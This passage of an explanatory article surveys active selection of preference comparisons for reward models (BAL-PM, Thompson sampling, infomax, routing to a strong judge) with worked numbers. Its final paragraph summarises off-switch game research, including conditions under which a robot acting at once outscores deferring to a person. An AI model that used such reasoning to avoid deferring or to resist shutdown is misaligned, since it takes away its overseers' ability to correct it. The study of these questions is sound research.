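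BAL-PM reached the same predictive quality as random choice with 33% fewer labels on Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries. All the labels came from the Reddit data, and the 2,284 news comparisons only tested the model on unfamiliar text, so the 68% is a saving in Reddit labels. BALD alone was no better than random choice on Reddit but helped on news. BAL-PM also beat three methods that add variety by sampling comparisons with probabilities based on their BALD scores.

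Dropping either term of the formula made the results worse on both datasets. Melo and colleagues plot the result for the entropy term alone but give no percentage, so it is unclear how much of the 33% comes from spreading the questions out. Random choice also repeated prompts as training went on, so a random draw without repeats would be a useful further baseline.

In another ablation, Melo and colleagues replaced the BALD score with total uncertainty but kept the entropy term, and the method did much worse. They attribute this to the noise in preference data, where labellers typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. This is good evidence that separating out epistemic uncertainty can help, even when the estimate is imperfect and comes from heads on a frozen model.

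With 24,000 comparisons, about a quarter of the full dataset, BAL-PM matched a model trained on all of it. Much of that saving comes from diminishing returns. If the 33% saving over random choice holds at that point, about 36,000 random comparisons would have done as well. The savings on Reddit were similar with frozen models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. BAL-PM may still select nonsensical prompts, because the entropy term would favour them if they are scattered across the embedding space.

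### Choosing the responses as well

BAL-PM selects from comparisons that already exist. If the developer can generate new responses, the selection rule can also decide which two to compare. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) drew prompts at random, generated 100 responses to each with Google's Gemini Nano, and tested several ways of picking two of them. They estimated epistemic uncertainty with a simple epistemic neural network, an ensemble of ten small heads with a penalty that keeps each head near its random starting weights.

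One rule, infomax, selects the pair of responses whose predicted preference probability varies most between heads. Another, double Thompson sampling, draws a head at random and selects its highest-scoring response, then keeps drawing heads until one gives a different response the highest score. If 30 draws don't produce a different response, it picks the second one at random.

The table gives the rewards from four equally plausible heads for four responses.

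| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| D | −5 | −1 | −5 | −1 |

Infomax compares C with D, where the margin is 4 or −4 and the BALD score is 0.87 bits. But every head scores C and D below A and B, so the answer will not help anyone choose a response. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, which has a BALD score of only 0.16 bits but concerns the two responses that might be best.

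In the experiments, infomax did very well early on but then fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest this is because infomax collects information whether or not it helps to find good responses. Double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth of the 30,000 labels that ordinary sampling used to reach the same quality. It also beat the best rule that used a single reward model without uncertainty.

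A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro scored each response, and the simulated rater chose between responses at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so the labels included disagreement. Two labels for the same comparison matched 62% of the time on average, about what a 75–25 split would produce. The ten heads predicted single labels no better than one reward model, but they predicted pairs of labels much better, which requires modeling what one label implies about another.

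Double Thompson sampling can still choose comparisons on which people are already known to be split, because it uses only which response each head ranks first and ignores how small the difference is. In the photosynthesis example, the plausible predictions run from 49% to 51%. Some heads put the page very slightly ahead and others the paragraph, so the rule may well compare the two again, although the BALD score is only 0.0001 bits.

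*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) also uses its selection rule to choose the prompt. It assumes a linear reward head and picks the prompt and pair with the largest √(dᵀH⁻¹d), the uncertainty of the margin in the Laplace approximation. Each label reduces the uncertainty in the direction it covers, so later picks shift to directions with fewer labels.

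One paper proves that choosing prompts uniformly at random can fail badly. In its construction, all but one of the prompts provide information about the same single direction, and the last prompt depends mostly on another. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, random choice has at least a 90% chance of missing the last prompt and learning the wrong preference for it. The true reward of the chosen response is then 6.9 points below that of the better one. The paper also proposes its own selection rule, for which the upper bound on this reward gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T (up to logarithmic factors), where T is the number of labels.

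The proof measures loss on the worst prompt. The loss in this example averages only 0.007 points over all 1,000 prompts, so the result matters most to a developer who cares about rare prompts.

The version of the rule in the proof treats agreement and disagreement differently. In the earlier example with 99 labels along one axis, the margin's uncertainty was 0.20 after an even split and 0.49 after unanimous answers. This rule would therefore select the unanimous direction first, even though the BALD scores were almost equal. The practical version drops the weights that depend on predicted probabilities, so it ranks both directions equally.

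In a test on film reviews with GPT-2, using the practical rule to choose 5% of the available comparisons gave a more accurate reward model than choosing 40% at random. The labels came from a classifier and contained no disagreement. The rule also did better on Anthropic's dialogue data, but there Das and colleagues built a training set in which more than half of the pairs had similar rewards, to show the importance of careful selection. These experiments show that coverage can matter a great deal, but under conditions that favour the method.

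### Large quality gaps

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these rules on a larger scale. Thirty open-weight models answered each prompt, an ensemble of heads estimated each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the rule being tested picked two of the responses. A language-model judge rated both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average became the preferred one. The researchers then used each dataset to fine-tune a model by DPO and to train a separate reward model.

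The table shows improvements over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the fine-tuned model and below 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

| Rule | Responses compared | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | +0.046 | +0.278 |
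| Infomax | The pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The best according to each of two random draws | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) | The best according to one draw and the worst according to another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the highest optimistic probability that one response wins | +0.120 | +0.339 |
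| DeltaQwen | One answer from a large Qwen model and one from a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice on both measures, although it had done best in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments. That study used the reward model to pick the best of 100 responses, which requires telling good responses apart, whereas Melikidze and colleagues trained new models on the collected pairs. Many of the pairs double Thompson sampling chose for them contained similarly strong answers, which provide a weak training signal.

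The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, select pairs of responses that probably differ a lot in quality. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs worked better than using 60,000 random ones. A label adds little information when the model already predicts the winner with 95% confidence, so the benefit must come largely from the contrast between the responses. This is especially clear with DeltaQwen, which collects no labels and treats the large model's answer as the better one. It had the highest score for fine-tuning, though by far the lowest for reward modelling.

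Another baseline had the judge rate all 30 responses and paired the best with the worst. It scored +0.111 and +0.318, close to DRTS and DeltaUCB, but required far more labelling. The heads are therefore useful for finding large gaps between responses with less labelling. Testing a rule that used only the heads' mean rewards would show whether their uncertainty estimates add anything.

Random choice of comparisons was hard to beat for reward modelling. Infomax's lead of 0.019 is within the noise. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more for this task than large gaps in quality.

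### Where random choice is enough

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection when models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters were trained by DPO on their own newly generated responses. The active rule chose the prompts with the highest entropy in the model's responses, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin. Win rates were no better than with random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

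The rule did prevent some failures. With Gemma 2B on harmlessness data, some runs with random pairs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points under one of the judges. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. The stronger base models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, showed much smaller differences.

This is weak evidence against BALD, because the entropy of the model's responses does not measure epistemic uncertainty about preferences. Responses to a request for a poem have high entropy because many poems are possible, even if the model knows what people like. Oh and colleagues tested only this rule and note that others may behave differently.

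The pool limits how many labels any acquisition rule can save. A perfect rule saves only 10% of the labels if 90% of the comparisons are equally informative and the rest are useless, but it saves 99% if only 1% are informative. Gleave and Irving's summaries may have been closer to the first case. A developer can also try simpler rules before training an ensemble, such as choosing the items with the fewest labels. That rule did about as well as the epistemic score in Lail's experiment.

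### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty can also determine when to consult a slower, more accurate model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model based on Llama 3.1 8B that reads both responses together and outputs the margin between them. When its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 judges the pair instead.

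The uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

where φ is a vector of features computed from the embedding of the pair, λ is a scaling factor and Σ is the Laplace covariance H⁻¹ in those features. The method also constrains the network's layers to help the embedding preserve distances between inputs, so that unfamiliar pairs stay far from the training data.

Xu and colleagues use only epistemic uncertainty to decide which comparisons to send to a better judge, reasoning that such a judge cannot remove disagreement between people. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for different shares of comparisons sent to the judge.

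| Share sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, which suggests that they were harder. Even so, routing by uncertainty reached 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

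The gains in policy training were smaller. When about 18% of pairs went to the judge, the trained policy's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% without a judge. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, random routing did slightly better at the smallest budget.

Random routing is also an easy baseline to beat. Xu and colleagues do not report results for sending the judge the pairs with margins nearest zero, which would test whether the epistemic estimate works better than total uncertainty. Their method also turns each verdict into a near-certain preference unless the judge declares a tie. If people split 70–30 on a pair and the judge picks the majority's choice, the resulting label has the right direction but omits the disagreement.

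### What an answer is worth

BALD measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. This can differ widely from the answer's value, which is how much it improves the decision that follows.

Suppose an assistant can either do nothing, which is worth 0 to its user, or take an action that is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Acting without asking is worth 0 on average. If the assistant asks first and the user answers correctly, it acts only when the action is worth +1, so the average result is 0.5. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the trouble it causes the user amounts to less than 0.5.

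Now suppose the assistant knows that people split evenly over the action. A random stranger's answer gives no information about what this user wants, so asking the stranger is worth nothing. Asking the user is again worth 0.5. If everyone shared the same unknown preference, the stranger's answer would also be worth 0.5. In general, an answer that matches the user's preference with probability q is worth q − 0.5 when q is at least 0.5.

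Once a reward model trained on anonymous labels has learned how people split on a question, it correctly assigns a BALD score near zero to another anonymous label on that question. But if a developer used that score to decide when the assistant should ask its own user, the assistant would not ask the questions on which people differ most.

An answer can also provide information without improving the decision. If the action is worth either +1 or +3, the user's answer still provides 1 bit, but the assistant should act in both cases. In the earlier table of four heads, an answer about C and D provides 0.87 bits but doesn't help the developer choose a response, because the developer would use neither. An answer about A and B provides only 0.16 bits, but it raises the expected reward of the chosen response from 1.5 to 1.73.

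The useful questions also change as the policy learns. Christiano and colleagues found that labelling clips only at the start of training worked badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the related point that questions chosen to improve the reward model overall do not necessarily improve the agent. Calculating an answer's value exactly would require working out how each possible answer would change the policy. BALD needs only the current predictions, which is a large part of its appeal. EPIG falls between these two approaches because it counts only information about comparisons the developer cares about.

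Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study the value of asking with a model in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. With the payoffs above, letting a perfectly informed person decide is worth 0.5, so a robot that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to leave the off switch working. The benefit depends on how informative the person's response is. If the robot is 90% sure that the action is worth +1, acting at once is worth 0.8, and deferring to a person who decides correctly with probability q is worth q − 0.1, so deferring is better only if q is above 0.9. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on five statistics.
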